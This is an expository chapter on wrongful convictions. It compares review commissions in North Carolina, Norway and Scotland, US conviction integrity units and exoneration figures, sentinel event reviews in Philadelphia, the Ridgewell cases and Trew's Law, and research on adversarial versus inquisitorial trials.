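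Since 2010 the commission has received more than $4 million in federal grants for cases where DNA testing might show innocence. Work under these grants has cleared 12 people, but in 16 cases the DNA results supported the conviction.

### North Carolina's uncertain future

In 2025 the state Senate voted to abolish the commission, which was asking the legislature for money to replace its case database. The commission was still operating in January 2026 under the 2006 law that created it. A state grant will pay for the new database. The federal grant for DNA testing was due to end in September 2025, and a government shutdown delayed the decision on the next grant.

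The commission now wants to be called the North Carolina Postconviction Review Commission because, it says, its work often confirms that a conviction was right. The new name may also make the commission easier to defend politically, since a body that receives more than 200 claims a year and clears about one person is an easy target for budget cuts.

State auditors gave the commission their highest rating in October 2025. They examined how it handles evidence, accounts for money and reports to the legislature, but not whether its refusals were correct.

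### Norway's power to reopen a case

Until 2004, a convicted person in Norway had to ask the convicting court to reopen the case. After several controversial cases in the 1980s and 1990s, parliament gave that decision to an independent commission. It has five members, who at the end of 2025 included a psychiatrist and an accountant. The chair serves a single seven-year term, and the justice ministry cannot instruct the commission on any case.

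If the commission reopens a case, a court of the same level as the original one tries it again. No appeal court has to agree first, so the commission doesn't have to predict whether senior judges will consider the conviction unsafe, as the English test requires. It still has to predict the effect of new evidence, which must seem likely to lead to an acquittal or a substantially better result. But the law also lets it reopen a case when special circumstances make the conviction doubtful and there are weighty reasons to examine guilt again.

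The commission applied these tests in 2025 when it turned down two parents convicted of abusing their baby twins. The mother later had another pair of twins, who developed rickets because of a lack of vitamin D during pregnancy, and the parents argued that the first pair might have had it too. The commission replied that the appeal court had already considered rickets in detail, and that an outside expert had found no sign of it in the first twins and thought it very unlikely. It concluded that the new births neither made an acquittal likely nor cast doubt on the conviction.

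Applicants get more help in Norway than in England, where few have a lawyer. The Norwegian commission must offer guidance to people who apply without one, and in 2025 it appointed defence lawyers for 72 people. It also shows the results of its investigation to the convicted person and the prosecution and lets both comment before it decides. Prosecutors can also apply to reopen an acquittal, for instance after a new DNA analysis.

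A commission with these powers can still refuse an innocent person's applications for years. A court convicted Viggo Kristiansen, who always denied guilt, and Jan Helge Andersen over the rape and murder of two girls at Baneheia, in Kristiansand, in May 2000. Norsk Presseforbund's *Rapport Baneheia saken* (2023) records that the commission refused Kristiansen's first six applications and reopened the case on the seventh by three votes to two. An appeal court acquitted him in December 2022, after nearly two decades in prison.

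Kristiansen's case is similar to Andrew Malkinson's in England. The two commissions had different tests and powers, but both repeatedly refused an innocent man, which makes it harder to blame the English failure mainly on the "real possibility" test. The Norwegian commission's vote to reopen the case was so close that, with one different member, it might have refused him a seventh time.

### Does a looser test lead to more referrals?

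Scotland's commission asks whether a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, which is one of the tests the Law Commission has suggested to replace England's. In 2025-26 the Scottish commission referred 14.7% of the cases that received a full review, compared with 6.8% in England, which seems to support the looser test.

But the Scottish figure represents only five cases, and the Scottish commission screens out many more applications before a full review. Only 34 of the 232 cases it concluded that year got one. It referred 2.2% of all concluded cases, compared with 3.1% in England. The two comparisons give opposite results, so neither is good evidence about the effect of the test. The mix of applications and the thoroughness of the investigations may matter more.

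Scottish applicants must receive written reasons and can respond to a provisional refusal. Such responses have changed the outcome only once in the past five years. Applicants can also apply again, as Michael Ross did. In 2008 a jury convicted Ross of murdering a waiter in Orkney in 1994. The Justice Gap's *Scottish CCRC takes another look at controversial 1994 Orkneys murder conviction* reports that the commission rejected his case in 2015 but agreed to a full review in 2026.

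New Zealand's law takes a middle course, requiring its commission to consider the chances of a successful appeal, but only as one factor in deciding whether a referral is in the interests of justice. A caseworker there could recommend referring a strong case even if they suspected the judges would reject the appeal. In December 2024, Canada's parliament approved a commission to review possible wrongful convictions, a task that had belonged to the justice minister.

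### How a conviction integrity unit works

The elected head of an American prosecutor's office, usually called the district attorney, can normally create a conviction integrity unit, choose its staff, reject its advice and close it. Prisoners write to the unit about their cases, often without a lawyer, and some never hear back. Defence lawyers and innocence organisations bring cases they have already investigated. Sometimes the office itself discovers a problem that affects many convictions, such as a corrupt police officer.

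How a unit clears convictions greatly affects how many it clears. *Post-Conviction Justice Bureau*, from the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, says the office's unit had exonerated more than 500 people by October 2025. Of those exonerations, 41 followed lengthy investigations. The other 468 convictions relied on the work of 14 police officers who faced credible accusations of misconduct. Dismissing those cases was reasonable because the evidence was no longer trustworthy, but the group probably includes some guilty people. Nobody established each person's innocence individually, as a North Carolina panel must.

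A unit's investigators are usually prosecutors from the office that obtained the conviction. Because the review is not a trial, what the defence may see depends largely on the office's policy and on state law. Some units share their files with the applicant's lawyers and investigate jointly with them, while others may tell the applicant little beyond the result. The United States has no general equivalent of Scotland's duty to give reasons or Norway's practice of inviting comments on the investigation.

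A unit can be very effective when it supports an applicant. Kenneth Windley became a suspect in the robbery of an elderly man in Brooklyn after using a money order stolen from the victim. He served 19 years of a sentence of 20 years to life. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office reports in *Brooklyn District Attorney Moves to Vacate Conviction and Free Man Serving Time* (2026) that its unit reinvestigated the case and that two other men were identified and confessed. In March 2026 prosecutors and Windley's lawyers jointly asked a judge to throw out the conviction. The judge did so and dismissed the case, and Windley left the courthouse free that day (Newsday, 2026).

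### Can an office judge itself?

One objection to conviction integrity units is that prosecutors should not investigate their own office's mistakes. They may know and like the colleagues who won the conviction, and admitting misconduct can damage the office's reputation or invite lawsuits. In New York Focus' *A Manhattan DA Candidate Touts Her Leadership of a Conviction Review Unit* (2021), critics complained that the head of Brooklyn's unit had long worked with the prosecutors whose convictions he was reviewing.

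Some evidence suggests that this affects what units say. Reporters examined exonerations in New York counties with a unit and found credible allegations in half of them that prosecutors had broken legal or ethical rules. New York Focus' *When Conviction Integrity Units Exonerate the Innocent, Prosecutors Escape Blame* (2025) reports that officials acknowledged misconduct by prosecutors in fewer than 20% of these cases but conceded mistakes by police in nearly 60%. The reporters relied on press statements, and some of the credible allegations may be untrue. Still, offices seem much more willing to blame the police than themselves. Brooklyn's unit is the only one in the state that regularly publishes reports on its findings, and even those reports do not name the prosecutors they criticise (New York Focus, 2025).

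*The Indelible Flaws of Conviction Integrity Units* goes further and argues that the units give prosecutors a "cloak of legitimacy" because each exoneration suggests that the system corrects itself, even though the practices that caused the error survive. That may be true of the system as a whole, but it is a poor reason to deny Windley his release. A better response is to publish the causes of each error, which an office can do without closing its unit.

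Defenders of the units reply that only prosecutors have the files and the power to concede. The claim about files is overstated, because commissions can get them too, and North Carolina's commission has found evidence that the agencies holding it believed was gone. The power to concede is a much stronger argument, because a court can end a case in a morning if the prosecutor agrees that the conviction was wrong, whereas an opposed application may take years.

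A prosecutor's office can concede a case that another body has investigated. In North Carolina, a local district attorney and defence counsel have jointly referred two cases to the commission. Joint referral gives the investigation to outsiders and keeps the advantage of the prosecutor's agreement, but it requires a district attorney who is willing to accept an unwelcome answer.

Many units have supported few or no exonerations. New York has 17 county units, and New York Focus (2025) found that nearly half had never supported one. Brooklyn's unit had supported 42, Manhattan's 17, Queens' 12 and the Bronx's 10. A unit in a small county may have no exonerations because few innocent people have applied, or because it exists in name only. The count alone doesn't show which, so a unit should also publish how many applications it receives, how many it investigates and why it rejects the rest.

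### Who secures exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations reports that conviction integrity units helped to secure 62 of the 147 exonerations first recorded for 2024 in the United States, or 42%. Innocence organisations, which represent prisoners, took part in 53. The two worked together on 22, and 54 exonerations involved neither.

The Registry points out that some of the 93 might have been exonerated anyway. A unit that agrees to an innocence organisation's request after years of work by the organisation's lawyers gets the same credit as one that finds the error itself. But the number of exonerations achieved without a unit or an innocence organisation has stayed fairly stable since 1989, apart from a few spikes, while the total has grown. This suggests that units and innocence organisations have added exonerations rather than just taking over cases that would have succeeded without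 them.

The work is also concentrated in a few places. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, whose unit was involved in eight of them. Cook County, which includes Chicago, accounted for 17 of Illinois's 20. An innocent person convicted elsewhere may have nobody to apply to.

### Why the count fell in 2025

By April 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025. *April 14* quotes the Registry's report as saying that this is the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013, when it recorded 87.

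Late reporting explains very little of the fall. If the total for 2025 grows by the same proportion as the total for 2024 did after its first publication, it will reach about 104. Comparing the first published figures for each year avoids most of the problem and still shows a fall of 50, or 34%, even though the Registry waited five weeks longer before counting the 2025 cases.

Offices may also have worked through the large groups of drug convictions linked to particular police officers. These groups cause many of the jumps in the yearly totals. In 2022, 99 of the 105 drug exonerations were in Cook County. Even if 2025 had no such group, the loss of 2024's 17 Houston cases would explain only about a third of the fall.

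The Registry's figures allow a rough check. Exonerations in cases where no crime took place, which include convictions for planted drugs, fell from 51 to 31. But exonerations for crimes that did happen also fell, from 96 to 66, so the missing drug cases cannot explain the whole decline.

Other cases show little sign of running out. Murder exonerations rose steadily from 1989 to 2024. Levy quotes the Registry's account of six Chicago men exonerated in 2025 over a single killing in 1987. They are among more than 50 people wrongly convicted through the misconduct of the detective Reynaldo Guevara and his partner. Brooklyn's unit says it has many more cases under review.

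The remaining possible explanation is the elections of November 2024, when voters chose new head prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, all of which had active units. In April 2025, the Registry warned that this made future numbers uncertain. The timing fits, and a new district attorney can slow a unit's work by moving its staff or contesting cases that the previous one would have conceded.

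Those three offices are unlikely to account for the whole fall. In 2024 California had 11 exonerations, Cook County 17 and Texas 26, so the three offices had at most 54, and that assumes every California case came from Los Angeles and every Texas case from Houston. To produce a drop of 50, their exonerations would have had to stop almost completely, but Chicago alone cleared six men over the 1987 killing. Changes of prosecutor probably contributed to the fall, but testing how much would require comparing each county's exonerations before and after each election, with the drug groups counted separately.

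## Case reviews that look for the causes of a wrongful conviction

A court that overturns a conviction seldom investigates why police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges all missed the mistake. An inquiry may look for causes, but in only one organisation, as the Henley review did with the Criminal Cases Review Commission. In a sentinel event review, people from every agency involved work out together why each check failed to catch the error, without deciding whom to punish.

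### An idea from medicine and aviation

A sentinel event is a bad outcome that points to wider weaknesses in a system. Hospitals and air-safety investigators have long reviewed such events. James Doyle proposed doing the same in criminal justice after two years as a visiting fellow at the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. His essay is the lead essay in the institute's *Mending Justice* (2014).

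Doyle gives the example of an operation on the wrong patient, in which investigators found at least 17 errors. Staff had covered the patient's face, a junior doctor assumed that a senior colleague had ordered the procedure, and nobody acted on conflicting charts. No single error could have caused the operation. Doyle calls this an organisational accident and argues that wrongful convictions happen in the same way.

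Doyle also thinks the Swiss cheese model can mislead reformers into repairing one slice at a time. Detectives' work depends partly on what they expect prosecutors to accept, and a change in one agency can cause trouble in another. For example, if police start swabbing every burglary scene, the laboratory may fall behind on rape cases.

Reviewers ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time. In Hallam's case, a disciplinary inquiry might examine only the detective who influenced the witness. In a sentinel event review, reviewers would also ask why nobody else was available to run the lineup and why the fingerprint examiner knew about the confession.

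### The Lex Street arrests

The institute backed several pilot reviews in 2014, including one in Philadelphia of the Lex Street killings. In December 2000, four gunmen killed seven people and wounded three in a house on Lex Street. Police arrested four innocent men, who spent 18 months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges before a trial, so the case was a near miss rather than a wrongful conviction. *Applying Sentinel Event Reviews to Policing* (Hollway and Grunwald, 2019) describes both the case and the review.

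Yvette Long, a survivor of the attack, identified Sacon Youk as one of the gunmen in her fourth police interview. At the same time, detectives happened to be interviewing Jermel Lewis, who knew Youk. They began to treat Lewis as a suspect, and he soon confessed and named Youk and two other men. His description of Youk's part matched Long's, but the guns he described did not match the cartridges at the scene. A senior prosecutor immediately agreed not to seek the death penalty if Lewis testified against the others.

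Pennsylvania law did not allow a murder charge based only on a co-defendant's word, so prosecutors first charged the other two men with lesser crimes. Long then identified both men at a hearing, a day after meeting the lead prosecutor, and prosecutors raised the charges to murder. Her identification satisfied the requirement for a second source, but she had identified neither man before Lewis named them.

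Three weeks after Lewis's confession, Shihean Black also confessed. He confessed again when police told him that the killers had used a gun later found in his possession. Police did not consider his confessions reliable enough to clear Lewis, but they started investigating him. A judge orally allowed prosecutors to withhold this from the defence temporarily, to protect a federal gun investigation. The case then moved to another judge, who did not know about the arrangement.

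In June 2002, a newspaper reporter revealed that police knew of another possible suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, after the judge refused them a second delay. Black and another man later confessed to the killings, and a court convicted two other people. The motive was a quarrel over a car, not the drug dispute that police had assumed.

### How the review worked

John Hollway's Quattrone Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the review. The 13 reviewers included people from the police, the prosecutor's office and the court, as well as three defence lawyers and a reporter who had covered the case. The agencies would not show their files to one another, so each gave its files to the centre, which built a timeline.

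The centre's staff interviewed 20 people, each time with an experienced practitioner from outside Philadelphia. They asked people to recount events moment by moment and explain what they had known at each point, in order to limit hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. Some senior officials had begun by saying that they already knew what had gone wrong.

The Quattrone Center's *Report of the Philadelphia Event Review Team on the Lex St. Massacre* (2015) identifies eight contributing causes. The table gives its main findings and recommendations.

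| What went wrong | What the team recommended |
|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors believed a false confession and doubted a true one | Record all interrogations. Have a prosecutor and an uninvolved police officer review every felony confession before charging |
| They relied on a witness whose account changed over at least six interviews | Interview witnesses fewer times, and list the differences between their statements |
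| A vacancy in the homicide division left the investigation with one layer of supervision instead of two | Have someone outside the investigation review arrest warrants |
| The trial judge did not know that prosecutors were withholding evidence | Give the new judge a checklist of orders and undisclosed evidence, and open prosecution files to the defence |
| Press coverage may have increased the pressure to make arrests | Shield investigators from the media |

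The review is most convincing on how one error led to the next. Long's identification made Lewis a suspect, his confession supported her identification, and she then identified the other men he had named. By the hearing, prosecutors had a confession and three identifications that agreed but were not independent.

The review is less convincing on how police obtained the confession. Hollway and Grunwald note that Lewis was not young or impressionable, that detectives questioned him for only a few hours, and that they did not appear to use coercion. But the team never heard Lewis's account of the interrogation because it had decided not to interview the four innocent men, partly to spare them further distress.

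It is also unclear how much the vacancy mattered. To find out whether it made a mistake more likely, researchers would have to compare many investigations that had one layer of supervision with many that had two.

### What Philadelphia changed

Philadelphia was slow to adopt some of the recommendations. Its police had already agreed to record interrogations in homicide cases, but had not fully done so by the end of the review. The team recommended open prosecution files in 2015 and again in 2019, when it reported on a second case. A senior prosecutor said then that the office was still working towards this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly agencies grapple with a wrongful conviction* (2019). By then, police had changed how they showed photographs to witnesses, and the courts had new rules on preserving evidence.

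In the second case, an actual wrongful conviction, a court convicted George Cortez of murder in 2012 and sentenced him to life in prison. A surviving victim had named him by a nickname, and police had confirmed whom she meant by showing her a single photograph. Another witness had named Cortez's brother Owen, who confessed in 2016. Police records contained little about whether anyone had pursued the witness's lead.

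The Quattrone Center's *Report of the Philadelphia Event Review Team on Commonwealth v. George Cortez* (2019) lists 12 contributing factors and 20 recommendations. It states that Philadelphia would not have arrested or convicted Cortez if the recommendations had been in place. That is too confident, because the victim believed she knew the gunman and might still have picked Cortez from a properly run lineup.

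The team also recommended showing witnesses photographs one at a time, although the evidence for that format had weakened by 2019. Showing the victim a single photograph was clearly a mistake, but the team could not determine from the case which kind of lineup would work best.

The published recommendation was to take extra care with uncorroborated identifications, and to investigate further before charging if specific information cast doubt on one. This was narrower than refusing every case with only one eyewitness, which a prosecutor told the Inquirer would be impractical because many rape cases depend on a single eyewitness.

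### Have the reviews reduced errors?

Nobody has shown that these reviews prevent wrongful convictions. The closest thing to an evaluation is *Instilling a Culture of Continuous Learning from Criminal Justice Systems Errors*, the final report on the federal grant for the Philadelphia project, in which Hollway, who ran the project, reports participants' opinions of it. Participants thought they had learned a lot about the system and had come to trust one another more. They also found some meetings tedious and doubted that their agencies could carry out every recommendation.

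The three-year grant produced one completed review. Philadelphia had three district attorneys during this period, including an interim one, and each change of personnel meant explaining the project again. The centre also helped build a database of about 5,000 cases with possible errors, but had not yet found a case in it to review.

Hollway and Grunwald cite scholars who attribute some of the fall in aviation accidents in the 1970s and 1980s to system-wide improvements. Wrongful convictions are much harder to count than crashes, so it would be more practical to test case reviews by whether they change what agencies do, such as whether police show witnesses a single photograph less often.

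### Lawsuits and secrecy

Hollway calls civil litigation the largest obstacle to these reviews. The Philadelphia team originally wanted to review the case of Eugene Gilyard, who was convicted of murder and later cleared, but he was suing the city. His lawyer would not promise to keep the review's interviews out of the lawsuit, so the team abandoned the case. Cortez had been shot two months after his release and had died, and members favoured his case partly because a lawsuit was therefore unlikely.

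Reviewing only old cases whose lawsuits are over makes people more willing to talk, but it can leave out the recent errors that agencies most need to understand. The Lex Street case was 13 years old when its review began, and by then some documents had disappeared and memories had faded. Although the lawsuits were over, only about half of the people invited to an interview agreed.

Hollway and Grunwald want laws that keep material from these reviews out of civil cases, as many states do for hospital reviews. Gilyard's lawyer had good reason to object, however, because an official might admit something in an interview that would help his client. The rules for American air-crash investigations offer a better compromise. Investigators must publish their data, but nobody can use their conclusions as evidence in a civil case.

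Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. The agencies in the Lex Street review never saw one another's files. Any of them could veto a recommendation, so the published list contains only what every agency was willing to accept. The team dropped several recommendations and edited nearly all the rest.

### Accidents and misconduct

The method assumes that most people involved were trying to get the right result. This makes sense for pilots, who are likely to be hurt if the plane crashes, but a detective who frames someone faces no such danger. Exoneration files also commonly show that evidence was concealed, in some cases deliberately.

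Hollway and Grunwald suggest looking for weaknesses in the system before considering discipline. Reviewers would ask whether a person knowingly broke the rules and whether a competent colleague with similar training might have done the same. If someone broke a rule deliberately, Hollway and Grunwald recommend coaching if competent colleagues might have done so too, and discipline or dismissal if they would not have.

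A review has difficulty establishing why a case went wrong when the most important person does not take part. Some defence lawyers believed that prosecutors in the Lex Street case had deliberately broken the disclosure rules. The review team blamed the judge's oral order and the transfer to another judge. But the lead prosecutor was terminally ill and did not take part, and the team chose not to comment on his motives. Its explanation is plausible but does not rule out misconduct.

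Doyle replies that removing a corrupt official leaves in place the people who hired him and failed to notice what he was doing. This is a good reason to investigate the system as well as the culprit, but not to treat deliberate dishonesty as an accident.

### Derek Ridgewell's other victims

Investigators can also use a known error to find others with the same cause. If a detective invented evidence in one case, his other cases need checking, even if nobody has complained. The authorities failed to do this with Derek Ridgewell, a British Transport Police detective who framed mostly young black men on the London Underground in the early 1970s.

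Winston Trew and three friends, later known as the Oval Four, were among them. In the CCRC's *Police Misconduct*, Trew says that Ridgewell and other detectives used threats and violence to make him sign a false confession to several thefts. He had alibis for those dates, and the jury acquitted him of the thefts. It still convicted him of attempted theft and assault at Oval station, where the only witnesses were police officers. He could not use an alibi against those charges because the officers had arrested him at the scene.

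The BBC investigated Ridgewell's cases in a July 1973 programme. In 1980 he went to prison for conspiring to steal from rail depots, and he died there two years later.

The first breakthrough came in 2013, when Stephen Simmons phoned a radio programme about his own conviction for stealing mailbags. A barrister on the programme told him to look up the officer, Ridgewell, online. Simmons learned that Ridgewell had later been convicted of the same kind of theft, and then found Trew's book about the detective. The CCRC referred Simmons's case in August 2017, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction the following January. Trew used that result in his own application and cleared his name in 2019.

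Courts were still quashing Ridgewell convictions in November 2026. The latest were those of Andrew Sam and Wayne Green, whom Ridgewell's squad had stopped at Tottenham Court Road station in January 1972, when they were teenagers. They pleaded guilty the next day, so they had no ordinary right to appeal against conviction. The CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer* (2026) reports that all 17 of its Ridgewell referrals have succeeded.

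*Two cleared 55 years on…* (Foot, 2026) reports that campaigners discovered Ridgewell's connection to Sam and Green only by searching old newspapers, where they found an account of the sentencing. A review in 1980 would have had fresher records and memories, and could have reached people while they were still young.

### Trew's Law

In September 2026, the charity APPEAL and researchers at the University of York proposed a law, named after Trew, that would make such reviews automatic. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) says that at least 64 serving or former officers went to prison between 2023 and 2026. No law requires anyone to review those officers' old cases, and no central system records whether anyone has.

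Under the proposal, an immediate prison sentence for an officer would trigger a review. Police and prosecutors would have to identify every finished case in which the officer played a material role, such as giving evidence or handling disclosure. An independent body would oversee decisions about which convictions were at risk, and the people affected would receive notice and the relevant evidence. The government would publish figures each year.

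This would remove the need for someone like Simmons to discover an officer's history by chance, and it would reach people who had pleaded guilty or never applied to the CCRC. It would not automatically overturn convictions, so guilty people would not go free just because a dishonest officer had worked on their cases.

*Trew's Law* (Akoo, 2026) quotes Trew as saying that the system would be simple and affordable. Whether it would be depends on how many cases each officer handled. Sixty-four officers were imprisoned over about four years, or about 16 a year. If each had played a material role in 100 convictions, reviewers would have about 1,600 cases to sort each year, almost as many as the number of applications the CCRC receives. They could quickly set aside many cases in which the officer's evidence was undisputed or had strong independent support.

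An officer's imprisonment is a clear trigger for reviewing their cases, but it can come late. It would have started a review of Ridgewell's cases in 1980, seven years after the BBC programme. It would also leave out officers who resign, die or lose their jobs without going to prison. A finding of serious dishonesty by a court or disciplinary panel would be a useful additional trigger. The same reasoning applies to laboratory staff, whose mistakes or misconduct can affect hundreds of cases, as happened in Houston.

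## Comparing adversarial and inquisitorial trials

In case reviews like Philadelphia's, reviewers look for weaknesses in agencies but take the form of the trial for granted. Trials are adversarial in the United States, England and other common-law countries. The two sides gather and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. Most of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial model, in which officials who must be neutral investigate the case and a judge questions the witnesses.

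### How each model is meant to stop a false story

An adversarial trial relies on an opponent to challenge the prosecution's story. Hallam's lawyer has a strong reason to attack that story and to offer another in which someone else stabbed the shopkeeper. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, compares this to science, where researchers try to disprove a theory instead of just reviewing the evidence for it. But the method works only if the two sides are roughly equal, and Findley argues that in America they are not. Prosecutors have the support of the police and the crime laboratories. A 1987 study that Findley cites found that court-appointed lawyers in New York had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases and 12% of their other felony cases.

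An inquisitorial trial relies on officials who are not supposed to care which side wins. A prosecutor or investigating judge must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and the results go into a file called the dossier. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes how the judge reads the dossier before the trial, lets each witness tell the story in their own words and then asks questions. The lawyers can then add their own questions, but they may not rehearse the testimony with witnesses beforehand. In Hallam's case, the dossier should include the taxi driver's call. A German prosecutor who came to doubt the case could recommend an acquittal.

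An inquisitorial judge needs some theory of the case to ask useful questions, and Damaska warns that the judge may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. The legal scholar Chrisje Brants, whom Findley quotes, makes a similar criticism of Dutch trials. Judges there mainly verify the prosecutor's version, so a mistake by the police can pass to the prosecutor and then to the judge without anyone trying to refute it.

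Continental judges must usually explain their verdicts in writing, which lets an appeal court check their reasoning in a way it cannot when a jury says only "guilty". However, judges may decide first and compose tidy reasons afterwards, a suspicion that Damaska acknowledges. French assize courts, where lay jurors and judges together try the most serious crimes, did not have to give reasons until 2012.

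### Partisan and neutral lawyers in the laboratory

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker led a series of experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial trials. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the claim that partisan lawyers uncover more facts. The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a stabbing where the only issue was self-defence. The students could buy facts in five rounds, and each extra fact cost more than the last. Half were told to win for a client, with part of their pay depending on the verdict, and the others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers also varied the share of facts that favoured the student's side, setting it at 25%, 50% or 75%.

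Partisan students investigated harder only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts were in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral students bought about 20. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The researchers combined the students' results in pairs to see what a judge would have received.

| Lawyers | Facts found | Facts presented |
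|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| Both partisan | 50% to 50% | about 50% to 50% |
| Both partisan | 25% to 75% | about 36% to 64% |
| One partisan (first figure), one neutral | 50% to 50% | 60% to 40% |
| One partisan (first figure), one neutral | 25% to 75% | about 33% to 67% |

Each kind of pair gave the judge about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20, but two partisan lawyers shifted the balance of those facts towards the side that was losing. This helps a defendant whom the early evidence incriminates, whether innocent, like Hallam, or guilty. It also helps the prosecution when the early evidence favours the defendant. The experiment cannot show which system is more accurate, because the stabbing was invented and had no correct verdict.

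The experiment also gave each student only one case. In their review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, Diamond and Zeisel point out that a busy public defender might respond to bad facts by seeking a plea deal and turning to a more promising client. The New York figures give this some support. If defence lawyers seldom investigate, the main advantage that partisan lawyers showed in the laboratory will seldom appear in court.

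Another experiment tested whether opposing lawyers can counteract prejudice. The researchers first gave half the participants a series of cases in which the act in question was usually unlawful. Everyone then heard the same 50 statements about a new case, 25 for each side. The earlier cases influenced verdicts less when two opposing presenters read the statements than when one person read them all. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what partisans tell them but are less critical of a neutral presenter's account.

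That is an advantage of opposing presenters, but continental trials have them too. Diamond and Zeisel note that prosecution and defence lawyers argue against each other in European criminal courts. The single presenter in the experiment therefore poorly represented an inquisitorial trial.

### When one side hides the decisive evidence

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and others published an experiment on disputes in which one party deserved to lose and held the information that would prove it. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

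The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when the deserving party had no idea what the opponent was hiding, but the adversarial procedure did better when that party had some idea. This makes sense, because a party's motivation to question the other side helps only if they know roughly what to ask.

Hallam's lawyer has nothing to suggest that the taxi driver exists, so an active judge would probably serve Hallam better. With disclosure, the lawyer would be better placed than the judge, so disclosure is especially important in an adversarial system. But an active judge also needs a clue, and a dossier that leaves out the call will not provide one.

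In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) analysed the disputes in which the decisive information was never revealed. Guerra and colleagues report that inquisitorial referees decided these disputes more accurately, while adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the stake equally. A criminal court cannot divide a verdict, although a plea bargain sometimes has much the same effect.

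Competition between experts can help people reach the right answer even when one expert wants to mislead them. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment in which people solved maths problems with advice from two experts who had seen the answer. One expert benefited when people answered correctly, the other had opposing interests, and nobody knew which was which. People still did better than those working alone, mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth. They improved further when the experts faced penalties for lying or a threat of verification. People also did better when the experts disagreed but exchanged reasons, a result more relevant to contested trials because experts there are less likely to agree.

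Economic models do not clearly favor one system either. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), Kobayashi and Froeb assume that an adversarial court compares the best evidence each side can find, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. They conclude that neither system is always better. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* presents a model in which cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes decisions worse.

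### Anchored narratives

In *Anchored Narratives* (1993), the Dutch researchers Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag build on Pennington and Hastie's story model to propose a way for judges to test a story. They argue that a good story is not enough for a conviction. Evidence must support each essential part of the story, and the two must be linked by a general belief that is safe to accept, which they call an anchor.

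For example, to conclude from the woman's testimony that Hallam was outside the shop, one must accept a belief such as "witnesses who are certain at trial are usually right". That belief is unsafe, and a safer one, "witnesses who immediately and confidently pick a suspect from a fair, blind lineup are usually right", does not apply to her. A judge would have to ask how she came to choose number four.

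The theory also requires that the anchors for different parts of a story be independent, and that judges state the story and anchors they relied on. Hallam's conviction would fail the independence requirement, because the confession and the fingerprint match both resulted from the identification. But the theory sets no exact standard for how safe a belief must be, so careful judges could still disagree.

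Dutch judges accepted a badly anchored story in the Schiedam park murder case. In June 2000, a man killed a ten-year-old girl and tried to kill her friend, an eleven-year-old boy who survived by pretending to be dead. Police came to suspect Cees B., a passer-by who had called them to the scene. He confessed under interrogation but soon retracted his confession. His presence and his confession made a complete story, but it depended heavily on the belief that an innocent man would not confess to killing a child. The boy's description of the attacker did not fit Cees B., and no DNA from the crime matched his.

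A trial court and an appeal court convicted him. Van Koppen criticised the conviction in a 2003 book. The next year another man confessed, and his DNA matched.

A later version of the theory puts more weight on alternatives. In *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, Mackor and van Koppen say that people should construct and compare competing scenarios that could explain the evidence. A neutral judge who follows this approach does part of what an opposing lawyer does in an adversarial trial.

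### Dutch and French reforms

The Schiedam case also showed the danger of relying on a dossier. Forensic scientists had told prosecutors that the DNA gave them serious doubts about B.'s guilt, but the judges never heard how serious those doubts were. After an official inquiry in 2005, Dutch authorities expanded the recording of interrogations in serious cases and arranged for uninvolved colleagues to challenge major investigations. They also set up a committee to re-examine some closed cases.

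One of those cases involved Lucia de Berk, a nurse serving a life sentence for seven murders and three attempted murders of patients. The appeal court had explained its verdict at length. It first found that she had poisoned a baby with digoxin, a heart drug, and then used that finding to help prove other charges with weaker evidence. Later expert evidence undermined the finding of poisoning, and the remaining evidence could not prove the other charges without it. A court acquitted her in 2010.

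Written reasons helped critics find this error, though they did not prevent it. Critics could see that much of the case depended on one death and concentrate on the medical evidence about it. Dutch law had made such criticism hard to use, because a new expert opinion about old facts was not normally grounds for reopening a case. Since October 2012, such an opinion can be grounds for reopening, and a convicted person can also ask for further investigation before applying to reopen the case.

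In France, the Outreau case showed how much can depend on one investigating judge. In 2001, a young judge, Fabrice Burgaud, took charge of an investigation into the sexual abuse of children in a northern town. A mother who had abused her own children accused many other people, and some children named them too. Burgaud treated these accounts as confirming one another. Other judges reviewed the suspects' detention but worked largely from his file. Courts acquitted 13 of the 17 defendants, six of them only on appeal in 2005. Some of those acquitted had spent about three years in jail.

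In response, a 2007 law required panels of three investigating judges. The government repeatedly postponed the panels, largely for lack of judges, and parliament repealed the requirement in 2016 before it took effect. Other changes survived, including recording interrogations in serious cases and the option of assigning more than one judge to complex investigations. A panel might have questioned Burgaud's theory, but three judges reading the same accounts could have made the same mistake.

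### Why known errors cannot rank the systems

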